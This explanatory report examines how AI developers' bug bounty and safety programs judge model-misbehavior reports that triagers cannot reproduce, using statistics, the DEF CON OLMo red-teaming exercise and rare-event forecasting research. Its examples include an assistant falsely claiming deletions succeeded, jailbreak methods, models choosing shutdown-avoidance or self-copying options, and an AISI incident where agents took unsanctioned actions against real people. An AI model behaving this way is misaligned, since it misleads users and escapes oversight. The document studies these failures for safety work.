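| OpenAI | Model behavior feedback form, or the Safety Bug Bounty if she can show plausible and material harm | Possibly, through the Safety Bug Bounty |
| Anthropic | An email address for model safety issues | The policy offers none |
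| Google | The reporting function inside the product | No |
| Microsoft | Its researcher portal, under "AI derived harm" | Typically not |
| Meta | Feedback channels outside the bounty program | No |
| xAI | An email address for its AI safety team | The file mentions none |
| 0DIN | No matching category | No |

She can therefore report the failure to every developer in the table, though she usually won't be paid. But she may still have to make the failure repeatable, even outside a bounty program. Anthropic asks people who write to its safety address to include enough detail for its staff to replicate the issue.

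### Why developers ask for reproduction

A developer has good reasons to distrust a transcript. Anyone can edit a screenshot. A coached transcript is harder to detect because every word in it is real. For example, a user could tell the assistant early in a session to confirm every deletion, whether or not it worked, and then send in only the last few messages. An employee who sees the same failure in a session he started himself can rule out both kinds of deception.

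Payment gives people a reason to fake reports. It also causes a problem with honest ones, because a program that paid for any single bad reply would reward people for repeating a prompt until the assistant failed. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and the assistant fails once in 1,000 attempts. A script could find a failure for about $10, and a program that paid $500 for each one would soon receive thousands of reports. Requiring a fixed minimum failure rate prevents this and lets reporters check whether a finding qualifies before they submit it.

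Programs also have to decide whom to pay when several people report the same flaw. Meta pays the first person to submit an issue, and Anthropic pays for the first report it received, provided its staff can fully reproduce it. Anthropic also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Engineers can often find a shared cause in ordinary code, but it is much harder to tell whether a model's false claims about a deleted spreadsheet and a sent email come from one flaw or two. Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks included this difficulty and the possibility that there are infinitely many of them. If staff can reproduce both failures, they can at least test whether one change stops both.

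This work has become harder since language models made reports easy to write. The bug bounty program at Elastic, a search software company, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so checking them all by hand would take 695 to 1,390 hours, or roughly one engineer's working time for those six months. Most of that effort would go to reports that the company ends up closing as informative or not applicable.

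Elastic's reports concern ordinary software, where one or two attempts may be enough to check a report. If every report had required fifty attempts of two minutes each, the attempts alone would have taken about 2,300 hours.

Other companies have responded to the same pressure. GitHub now enforces its requirement for a working proof of concept more strictly, and reports that some other programs have shut down entirely. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical as Not Applicable. HackerOne screens incoming reports with its own AI system, and Elastic's triage software examines only those that pass. The Elastic software's decisions matched human ones on 85 percent of 764 past reports, and it costs about $2 for a typical report, but a person still makes every final decision.

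### Checking that a fix worked

A developer also needs to reproduce a failure to check whether a fix worked. If the assistant misreports half of all deletions before a change and a quarter afterward, a short test will show the improvement. A halving in the rate of a rare failure is very hard to detect.

Suppose the failure rate is *p*₁ before the change and *p*₂ after it. A standard approximation gives the number of independent attempts needed on each side:

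*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly find a difference about one time in twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will detect a real improvement of this size about four times in five.

For a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the part in square brackets is about 0.0015 and the squared difference is 0.00000025. Dividing the first by the second gives about 5,995, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 47,000. The developer would need about 47,000 attempts before the change and another 47,000 after it.

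| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Attempts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 275 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

In the last row, the developer would expect about 47 failures before the change and 23 or 24 after it, and someone would have to find them among 94,000 replies. Across both rounds, the automated judge described earlier would flag about 60 of these failures, but it would also wrongly flag more than 1,000 good replies, and people would have to read every flagged reply.

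This is a strong reason to prefer failures that staff can trigger often, though it is weaker when the developer can replay the original conversation. In the earlier example, replay raised the chance of a false claim from 0.2 to 40 percent. Detecting that a fix had halved the rate would take about 23,500 new sessions with the fix and as many without it, but only 79 replays of each kind. The developer would still need to check other conversations. A fix that removes a failure is also easier to confirm than one that halves it. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, a run of 2,995 attempts without a failure would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

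### Why this does not justify rejection

These are reasons to check a report, and often to refuse to pay for it, but they don't show that a developer should close a report as invalid because its staff could not repeat the failure.

If the company still has its own record of the conversation, an employee can check for fabrication by comparing it with the user's transcript, which will expose an edited reply. The employee can then read the earlier messages for signs that the user coached the model. Replaying the conversation is a poor test for coaching, because a model that the user told to confirm every deletion will probably do so in every replay, while a genuine failure may occur in only a few. A company without a record may be unable to tell whether the report is genuine. It can reasonably decline to pay in that case, but it has not established that the user made anything up.

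Fair payment and duplicate reports affect who should be paid, but whether to keep a report is a separate decision. Programs already have outcomes between a full reward and a rejection. Microsoft pays a tenth of the usual amount for an incomplete report, so a critical code injection flaw can earn $3,000 rather than $30,000. Meta may pay for a later report that shows a vulnerability is still there or is worse than its staff first thought, and then reconsider the reward for the original report. A program could keep a report of a failure that hasn't been repeated, mark it unconfirmed, pay nothing for now, and return to it if someone else reports the same failure.

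The flood of machine-written reports is a burden, but Elastic's figures suggest that reproduction only partly controls it. Elastic rejects about 70 percent of reports at the analysis stage, before anyone tries to reproduce them, and confirms about half of those it does try to reproduce. The rest often fail because the researcher used an old version or because the software was behaving as it should under those settings. Elastic can fairly call reproduction "decisive" for search software, but a few failed attempts cannot settle a claim about a behavior that occurs once in twenty sessions.

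Rejection can also harm the person who made the report. GitHub warns that closing a report as Not Applicable may affect the researcher's standing on HackerOne. Meta's *Hacker Plus Program* uses similar labels to calculate each researcher's ratio of valid to invalid reports. Under such systems, a researcher who honestly reports a rare failure risks being treated like someone who submits unchecked chatbot text, which gives her a reason not to report the next one.

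A fix is hard to check mainly when it changes the model, and a developer may have other ways to prevent the harm. Anthropic removed suspect code from Sonnet 4 even though its engineers had never reproduced the fault there. In the spreadsheet case, the developer could have the software check the folder after every attempted deletion and warn the user if the file is still there. An engineer could test that warning by locking a file and asking the assistant to delete it. The check would work the same way whether or not the model told the truth, so testing it wouldn't take 47,000 attempts.

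## How to judge a report when repeat attempts fail

Google began offering rewards for bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. In the first year, it received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to mitigate the problem, similar to the rate across all of Google's bug bounties.

Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce what a reporter had seen, even with a well-written report and a clear screen recording. When an attempt failed, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the misbehavior happened "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

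Suppose a triager considers three explanations equally likely: he set up the test wrongly, the report is false, or the failure happens once in a hundred attempts. He then gets ten clean results. The first two explanations guarantee this outcome, and the third gives it a 90 percent chance. Because the outcome was likely under all three, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the rare failure only from 33 to 31 percent. A hundred clean attempts would lower it to 15 percent, and 300 to about 2 percent.

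The other two explanations would remain equally likely however many attempts he made, because both predict clean results every time. He needs a different kind of evidence to find out whether he is testing under the wrong conditions or the reporter is mistaken.

### Two rules for ten attempts

Suppose a program's triagers try to reproduce each reported failure ten times. The program could accept a report if the failure appears at least five times, which is one way to apply a 50 percent requirement like OpenAI's, or if it appears at least once. The table gives the chance that a true report passes under each rule.

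| True failure rate | At least five failures in ten | At least one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 15% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 1% | Almost zero | 10% |
| 0.1% | Almost zero | 1% |

The five-failure rule is stricter than it looks. If a failure happens exactly half the time, the report meets the requirement, yet a triager would reject it 38 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the report would need to describe a failure with a true rate of about 70 percent. The one-failure rule works much better for failures that happen in at least a tenth of attempts, but a triager using it will still reject nine out of ten reports of a failure that happens 1 percent of the time.

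A triager can err by closing a true report (a false rejection) or confirming a mistaken one (a false acceptance). False acceptances can happen even under the one-failure rule if the triager relies on another model to read the replies instead of seeing the misbehavior himself. The automated judge described earlier wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of good replies. At that rate, it would flag at least one good reply in 10 percent of ten-attempt tests and in 67 percent of hundred-attempt tests. A person who reads the flagged replies can catch most of these mistakes.

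A false acceptance can also happen when the failure is real but the reporter has misunderstood it. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a system behaves properly 99 percent of the time, anyone can find a bad reply in about 100 guesses. Suppose a user reports that writing in capital letters makes the assistant lie about deletions. The triager tries capital letters, sees one lie in ten attempts and accepts the report, but he might have seen as many lies with ordinary letters. To check the user's explanation, he would have to run the same test without capitals and compare the counts.

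A triager should record a count, such as "1 of 10", and the test conditions, rather than only "reproduced" or "not reproduced". A colleague can then add more attempts to the count later.

### Let severity set the number of attempts

Ten attempts may be too many for a trivial complaint and far too few for a serious one. A triager can decide how rare the failure would have to be for the company to reasonably leave it alone, then make enough attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if it occurs at that rate.

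If the assistant sometimes apologizes too much, the company might ignore anything rarer than one reply in ten, and 29 attempts would be enough. For false claims about deletions, it might set the limit at 1 in 1,000, which requires 2,995 attempts. For an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch, even 1 in 100,000 might be too often, and testing for that would take about 300,000 attempts. Few companies would run that many for one report. The more serious the report, the less a few failed attempts to reproduce the behavior should count against it, and the more the developer needs other evidence.

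Whether to keep investigating also depends on the costs of pursuing a false report and of closing a true one. Suppose further investigation takes $500 in staff time, and wrongly closing a true report would allow $100,000 of harm that the investigation could have prevented. Investigating is worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being true. If the harm were only $600, the chance would have to be above 83 percent. In the earlier example, the probability of a rare failure was still 31 percent after ten clean attempts, which easily justifies more work if the harm would be $100,000.

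Reporters have a reason to exaggerate if a higher severity rating gets them more attention. Of the 17 open-source maintainers whom Ayala and colleagues interviewed, 11 had received reports that overstated the severity of a bug. One said that people would "check off all the maximums" to get a higher bounty. A triager should therefore ignore the reporter's severity rating and work out what would happen to users if the report were true.

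### The 2024 exercise on OLMo

Generative Red Team 2, a DEF CON exercise on the language model OLMo in August 2024, is a detailed public example of reviewers demanding statistical evidence from people used to sending a single demonstration. The organizers deliberately filled OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, with claims that nobody could fully meet. A panel from the Allen Institute for AI and the UL Research Institutes played the vendor. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to McGregor and colleagues.

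Participants had to show that the card was wrong or left out something important. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer recalls that one of the card's claims was that OLMo would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. That claim allows for one bad answer in twenty, so a single bad answer does not contradict it. If the true refusal rate were 90 percent, a participant would need about 185 samples to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

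AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* had tried to explain to participants in advance that single samples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation. It also promised that independent experts would help settle disputes between participants and the panel. Judges graded each report on whether it described a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the behavior, and whether the evidence was sound. AI Village's *Rubric* gave judges a short code to send back in place of written comments if they were overwhelmed.

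Because the software logged every prompt and reply, the panel could check a participant's argument against the full data. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own results. McGregor and colleagues write that a commercial program would have blocked the people who sent these reports.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes judges working nonstop through the weekend to evaluate reports by hand. They checked every report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually for showing only a single example of a known failure.

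In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley reproduces the panel's reply to his report. The panel thought he was "on to something" but asked him to quote the model card sentence he was disputing and to compare the card's failure rate with the one he had observed. He asked at the judges' table what a model card was. He then added nine prompts and the percentage of bad replies, and resubmitted the report.

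After half a day, the organizers revised the payments, offering $500 for evidence that the card needed changing and adding a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation. The judges then reviewed all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, which participants could now mass-produce to earn $50 each. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

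McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who was annoyed when the panel refused his single prompts, and again when it closed the $50 tier to jailbreaks. They believe he would not have kept going without the small early payments. He later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 matches the total Farley reports for himself. On the first night, Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted a report at 3 a.m. The panel asked for more data before it paid him his first $500.

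Shea-Blymyer had to show that the failure he found was broad. He asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and the model summarized that bill and gave it a number. He submitted eight such prompts with detailed statistics on each. The reviewers replied that he was close but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more and won the prize for the best single report. The new prompts were evidence that the model would invent legal information for a whole class of requests, while repeating the first eight would only have improved the estimates for those eight questions.

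Some of the panel's decisions resulted from the judges' own limits. Shea-Blymyer's first successful report had involved Japanese and Korean. On the second day, the organizers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading submissions in other languages. After that, a failure that occurred only in Korean could not qualify, however often it happened.

While processing reports, the panel also found a mistake in its own setup. OLMo ran with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of refusing outright as the panel had expected. This made jailbreaks easier. A triager who had tested the same reports on a correctly configured copy might have rejected some of them as false.

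DEF CON was an unusually good place to gather this kind of evidence. Everyone tested the same model, the software kept complete logs, and participants could walk up to the judges for help. The tool accepted only single prompts, so a new attempt took little effort. One of Farley's reports still failed because he ran out of time to count the results. The spreadsheet user might need 20 sessions of ninety messages each to collect 20 different examples.

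The two tiers are more widely useful than the 20-prompt requirement. McGregor and colleagues recommend that vendors aim for systematic findings but also recognize single examples, with limits to keep people from mass-producing them. A developer could treat a failure that appeared once in a long session the same way, recording it and giving the reporter modest credit, but saving larger rewards for evidence of how often it happens.

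### Why reviewers reject reports

Almost all research on rejected reports covers ordinary software, and it does not show how often a failed reproduction leads to rejection. Zheng and colleagues studied a collection of 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had rejected 1,400, or 14 percent. They give no separate figure for problems that reviewers could not reproduce, and companies may treat undisclosed reports differently.

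Other studies suggest that failed reproduction is one difficulty among many. When Ayala and colleagues asked maintainers to rate 12 challenges of reviewing bug bounty reports, difficulty reproducing the bug ranked eighth. The top-ranked challenge was dealing with reporters who cared more about money or official credit than about security. One maintainer said some bugs were impossible to reproduce because the reporter had used a tool that cost money or was available only in certain regions.

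*IssueLighter* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Sun and colleagues of more than 600 invalid bug reports. Most resulted from testing errors, misunderstandings of what the software was supposed to do, and faults in outside code. Reports about language models could be invalid for the same reasons. For example, the spreadsheet user might have looked in the wrong folder.

*Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) examined 576 reports that Firefox and Eclipse developers had labeled non-reproducible. It identified 11 likely reasons, including intermittent bugs, missing information, and reports that had failed to get developers' attention. In that last group, developers may not have tried very hard to reproduce the bug. The 13 developers surveyed said they closed duplicates and false alarms with an explanation, but tried to collect more information when a report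 was incomplete or the bug was intermittent. A triager could sensibly make the same distinction for reports about language models.

A reviewer's decision may also depend on who sent the report. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports with very similar text but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60 percent of the pairs and the worse result in 25 percent. In the rest, the two had equal reputations. This suggests bias but doesn't prove it. Their example compares two reports of the same weakness sent to different organizations, which may have had different reasons to care about it. Experienced reporters may also supply better screenshots or videos, which a comparison of text would miss. Any such bias would work against ordinary users who report a model's misbehavior, since most have no reputation on these platforms.

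Automated triage accepts some invalid reports and rejects some valid ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 reports of leaked information, it marked as invalid only 29 percent of those that human reviewers had rejected. That rose to 86 percent after they added examples of past rejections with the reasons, but people had accepted about four in ten of the reports it then called invalid. A developer could use such a system to decide which reports to read first, but it would be risky to let the system close them.

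### Check the developer's own record

If the company still has a log of the original conversation, its staff may be able to confirm the incident without reproducing it. Google's bounty staff sometimes tried to repeat a failure partly to generate logs for the product team. The original log would be more useful to that team because it records the conditions under which the failure happened.

In the spreadsheet case, an employee would use the conversation ID to find the session, compare it with the user's transcript, and check what the deletion tool returned. If the tool returned an error and the assistant then said the file was gone, the incident is confirmed, no matter how many later attempts fail to reproduce it.

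In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) give this as a reason for Google to direct complaints about a model's content to the feedback button inside its products, which captures details such as the model version and the user's context. The button helps with unknown conditions, but someone who notices the failure the next morning, as the spreadsheet user's colleague did, may no longer have the conversation open.

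Logs can also show how common a failure is in real use. Suppose an automated search finds 20,000 sessions in which the deletion tool returned an error. Staff could read a random sample of 200 replies, since a search for the word "deleted" would also match "the file could not be deleted". If 12 of them falsely claimed a deletion, the estimated rate would be 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 10 percent. That implies roughly 700 to 2,000 misled users, which could not be estimated by testing new sessions.

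Privacy limits how far a company should search its users' conversations. The user's session contains the addresses of customers who never agreed to let anyone read them, and the 200 sampled sessions belong to people who did not report anything. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted its engineers in 2025. A company can use its reporting form to ask for permission to open the one reported conversation. For the wider search, software can remove names and show staff only the tool's error and the sentence that followed it. If a company reads only conversations that users have submitted, it avoids most of the privacy problem, but its sample will contain too many failures.

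Companies also delete old logs, so staff should save the reported session when the report arrives, before triage. Outsiders cannot inspect the log, so they have to trust the company's account of it. A program could let independent experts examine the log when the reporter and the company disagree, much as the organizers did for disputes at DEF CON.

### Replay the original conversation

A developer is better able than any outsider to use prefix replay because it has the model version, the system prompt and the tool's original output. If its staff restart the conversation just after the failed deletion and the assistant makes the false claim in 30 of 200 replies, they have reproduced the failure and measured how often it occurs from that point.

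If all 200 replies are truthful, the failure rate from that point is probably below 1.5 percent. If the log also matches the user's report, the incident still happened, and two main explanations remain. The model may have happened to sample an unlikely reply, or something on the server may have differed from the replay, as with Anthropic's token-selection error. If the log shows which server handled the request, engineers can look for other complaints from that day about replies from the same server.

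Google noted that a problem can disappear and later reappear as a model's training changes. With the user's permission, a developer could therefore keep the saved conversation and replay it on each new version. Software teams routinely keep such tests for bugs they have fixed, though here the developer would never have managed to repeat the failure. Testing each release would take a few hundred short replies.

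### Keep the report as unconfirmed

When there is no log and replays don't reproduce the misbehavior, a developer can keep the report without endorsing it. Firefox's bug tracker has the labels WORKSFORME, UNCONFIRMED and INCOMPLETE for uncertain reports. These labels can be misleading if nobody updates them. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) mentions Firefox reports that were labeled WORKSFORME or INCOMPLETE even though another field in the same record listed them as fixed.

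For language models, a developer could separate what happened once from what its staff can repeat:

| What staff found | Status |
|---|---|
| The failure recurred in tests or replays | Confirmed, with a measured rate |
| The log matches the report, but every repeat was clean | Confirmed incident, rate unknown |
| There is no log, and every repeat was clean | Unconfirmed |
| The log contradicts the report | Rejected |

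Each entry should include the number of attempts and the conditions. For the employee's original test, it might read, "The behavior appeared in 0 of 10 new sessions where nothing blocked the deletion. Blocked deletions were not tested." Anyone who reopens the file can then see what to try next.

An unconfirmed report should not count against the person who sent it. HackerOne adds 7 points to a reporter's reputation for a Resolved report and none for an Informative one. It deducts 5 points for Not Applicable and 10 for Spam. A company that uses the platform could close an unrepeatable report as Informative without penalizing the reporter. However, reviewers also use that label for real but minor bugs and for reports outside a program's scope, so nobody could later pick out the unconfirmed failures that might still be real.

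Unconfirmed reports can pile up without anyone looking at them again. Bug bounty programs are already struggling with volume. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research. A developer can limit the work by reopening an unconfirmed report only when something changes, such as when a similar report arrives or someone discovers a server fault on the same date.

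### Pool reports from many people

Several reports of the same behavior may be convincing together, even if nobody can reproduce it. If 20 people who do not know one another each describe an assistant claiming to have deleted a file that was still there, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

For a failure that happens only sometimes, an independent report from a second person is some of the best evidence a triager can get. Bug bounty programs are badly set up to notice it, because they usually pay the first reporter and close later reports as duplicates. One maintainer told Ayala and colleagues about a second report that came with code, screenshots and tests. He had to credit the first reporter and mark the better report as a duplicate.

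Regulators who monitor drugs after they go on sale have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but usually cannot repeat what happened and do not know how many people took the drug without trouble. One of their tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a side effect with the share for all the other drugs in the database.

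Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver damage, and 6,000 reports about other drugs, 30 of which mention it:

(20 / 1,000) / (30 / 6,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Liver damage makes up four times as large a share of the new drug's reports. The counts are small, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.3 to 7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The ratio is a good reason to investigate, though it does not show that the drug makes liver damage four times as likely.

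The same calculation would work for 1,000 reports about one AI model and 6,000 about others, with false claims of finished work in place of liver damage. Nobody would have to reproduce any of the 20 reports first. But the ratio can miss a failure that all the models share, since it would appear about equally often in each model's reports. The ratio also falls when users report more of a model's other problems. If users sent another 1,000 reports about the first model's flattery, the 20 false claims would make up 1 percent of its reports, and the ratio would drop to 2.

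Duplicates can create a false signal. If 10 of the 20 reports were extra copies of one user's complaint, only 10 of the remaining 990 reports would describe a false claim, and the ratio would fall from 4 to about 2. Staff can remove copies by matching conversation IDs or the time of the incident, though anonymous reports are harder to match. The aim is to remove repeated reports of the same event while keeping reports of similar failures in separate events.

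Publicity can distort the ratio even more. Suppose a newspaper describes the false deletion claims, and 40 more users of that model remember similar experiences and report them. The database would then contain 60 such reports out of 1,040, and the ratio would rise from 4 to 11.5 without any change in the model. All 40 new reports might be true, but users of other models had no article to prompt them. Publicity can also change how a model behaves, as it did when Grok 4 searched the web for its surname and found a meme about an earlier failure. Analysts can reduce these problems by calculating the ratio separately for reports that arrived before the article.

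Pooling reports across companies would give the best comparison, but the arrangements for it barely exist. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw. The 12 reporting systems they surveyed also sort failures into different categories, so one database's count of deceptive replies may not be comparable with another's. Their own system, FLARE-AI, produces reports in a standard machine-readable format and is designed to send each one to several organizations at once. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

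FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which protects its users but leaves recipients to combine the reports. If a user sends one report to five organizations that later merge their databases, her experience could be counted five times unless every copy has the same identifier.

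## Which failures the rules leave out of the record

A database that merged every company's reports and counted nothing twice would still hold only the failures that somebody noticed, reported and got past a triager. For any one kind of failure, the expected number of confirmed reports in a year is a product:

confirmed reports = occurrences × *P*(noticed) × *P*(filed) × *P*(in scope) × *P*(repeated)

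Each probability applies only to the failures that passed the previous step, and "repeated" means that a triager reproduced the failure to the program's standard. Because the probabilities multiply, a single very small one can keep a failure out of the record even if the failure happens very often.

### Two failures under a 50 percent rule

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with an assistant that has two faults. Failure A occurs in 60 percent of conversations that contain a certain unusual input, but only one conversation in 10 million contains it. That makes ten such conversations and six failures a day. Failure B can occur in any conversation and does so in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 times a day.

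In this example, users notice half of all failures of either kind, one in fifty of those who notice files a report, and every report is in scope. The triagers try to reproduce each reported failure ten times and accept the report if the failure occurs at least five times.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences a year | 2,190 | 365,000 |
| Reports filed | 22 | 3,650 |
| Chance that a report passes | 83% | Effectively zero |
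| Confirmed reports | 18 | 0 |

Anyone reading the confirmed reports would conclude that the assistant has only one fault, and would miss B, which is 167 times as common. Requiring only one failure in ten attempts would hardly help, because the program would still confirm a report of B only about once every three years.

Every failure has a rate when its trigger is present and a rate across ordinary use, and the trouble with the rule is that a reproduction test measures only the first. The comparison may look unfair because it mixes the two. A's 60 percent is its rate on one input, while 1 in 100,000 is a rate over all conversations. Measured over all conversations, A happens six times in 100 million.

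Whether B could pass depends on how it is spread across conversations. If one conversation in 60,000 reaches a state in which the assistant misbehaves 60 percent of the time (again 1 in 100,000 overall), a prefix replay from that state would pass as easily as a test of A. If every conversation instead carries the same tiny risk, replaying a saved conversation won't make the failure likely, so no reporter can meet the rule.

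The rule still suits attacks, because an attacker can send failure A's input as often as they like. But someone who reads a list of attacks as a description of how the model usually goes wrong will get a distorted picture.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied the same problem from the developer's side in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A company tests a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then releases it to answer billions. The researchers wanted to predict from the small test what would happen in deployment.

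They start by measuring the elicitation probability of each test request. From these probabilities Jones and colleagues forecast several quantities, two of which separate A from B. "Behavior frequency" is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it counts more or less what a 50 percent rule would accept. "Aggregate risk" is the chance that at least one of *n* requests produces the behavior when each gets a single reply:

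1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Failure B is evenly spread, with every *p* equal to 0.00001. Its behavior frequency is zero at any threshold a program would use, yet its aggregate risk is 63 percent over 100,000 conversations and 99.995 percent over a million. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single request had a high elicitation probability.

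To forecast beyond the test set, the researchers look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and then extend the line. This method is based on extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns. The straight line corresponds to the pattern called the Gumbel distribution.

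A simplified example needs only two points. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by a third again:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
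| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 26% (forecast) |
| 10 million | 40% (forecast) |

Based on the forecast, a developer whose thousand test requests each produced the misbehavior at most 1 percent of the time would expect one request in ten million to produce it 40 percent of the time, but would not know what that request says.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used as few as 100 of these to forecast results for up to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time across the settings, and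 86 percent of the time when they forecast 90,000 requests from 900.

The Gumbel method was far more accurate than the obvious alternative, which is to fit a bell curve to all the scores, most of them near the middle, and use its tail to predict the extremes. The bell curve underestimated the highest probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. For behavior frequency, the bell curve forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, and the Gumbel forecasts by a factor of six or seven.

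One experiment came closer to testing misbehavior that no user provokes. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability that the model would pick that option, and the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Picking an option on a synthetic question is also very different from taking the action.

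The models tested belong to the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, long since superseded, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on them. Two other limits matter more. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, far short of the jump to billions of requests. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, which fails when attackers adapt or people find new uses for a product. In addition, each line is based on only ten points, so one unusual test set can change the forecast substantially.

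### What later work adds

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this problem tends to grow. A freshly trained model often produces undesirable output, and later safety training makes that output improbable but not impossible. Failures that were once common therefore become too rare to meet a fixed reproduction threshold.

Most of the work in measuring such failures is sampling, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce it. The tester samples from an altered model that gives bad replies often, then weights each bad reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply with a probability of 0.001 under the real model and 0.1 under the altered one counts as one hundredth of a failure.

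*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses an altered model, building a deliberately unsafe version to estimate how often the safe one would give a harmful reply to a given prompt. It found that in many cases such replies were rare but would still occur at the scale of a real deployment. The method needs the model's weights, so only the developer could apply it to a commercial model. The researchers chose prompts with a fair chance of drawing harmful replies so that they could check the estimates. The method is therefore less tested on ordinary requests, where sycophantic or invented replies may be extremely unlikely.

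*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused aims. Forecasting, as Jones and colleagues do it, suits a developer who wants to know when rare failures might begin to appear, while direct estimation gives the probability of a particular rare event. The paper also warns that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. This warning applies equally to bug bounty reports.

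*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is most useful to outsiders because it estimates rare behavior without access to the weights. It points out that OpenAI's practice of replaying past conversations on a new model becomes imprecise once events are rare enough. Its own method looks for regions of possible prompts where severe behavior concentrates. This should work better for failures like A, which have a trigger to find, than for a version of B that is spread evenly across all prompts.

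### Incidents that entered the record without a repeat

Some of the best-documented misbehavior of 2026 became public without a triager reproducing it. On July 28, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had been running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, then searched all the transcripts with software and had experts read them.

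According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. The institute counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 35). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent, with an interval of 0.5 to 15).

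These intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and working materials that later agents found and used, so an early failure made later ones more likely. AISI adds that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The clean results are also uncertain, because five other models split the remaining 44 runs, about nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still misbehave in more than a quarter of runs overall.

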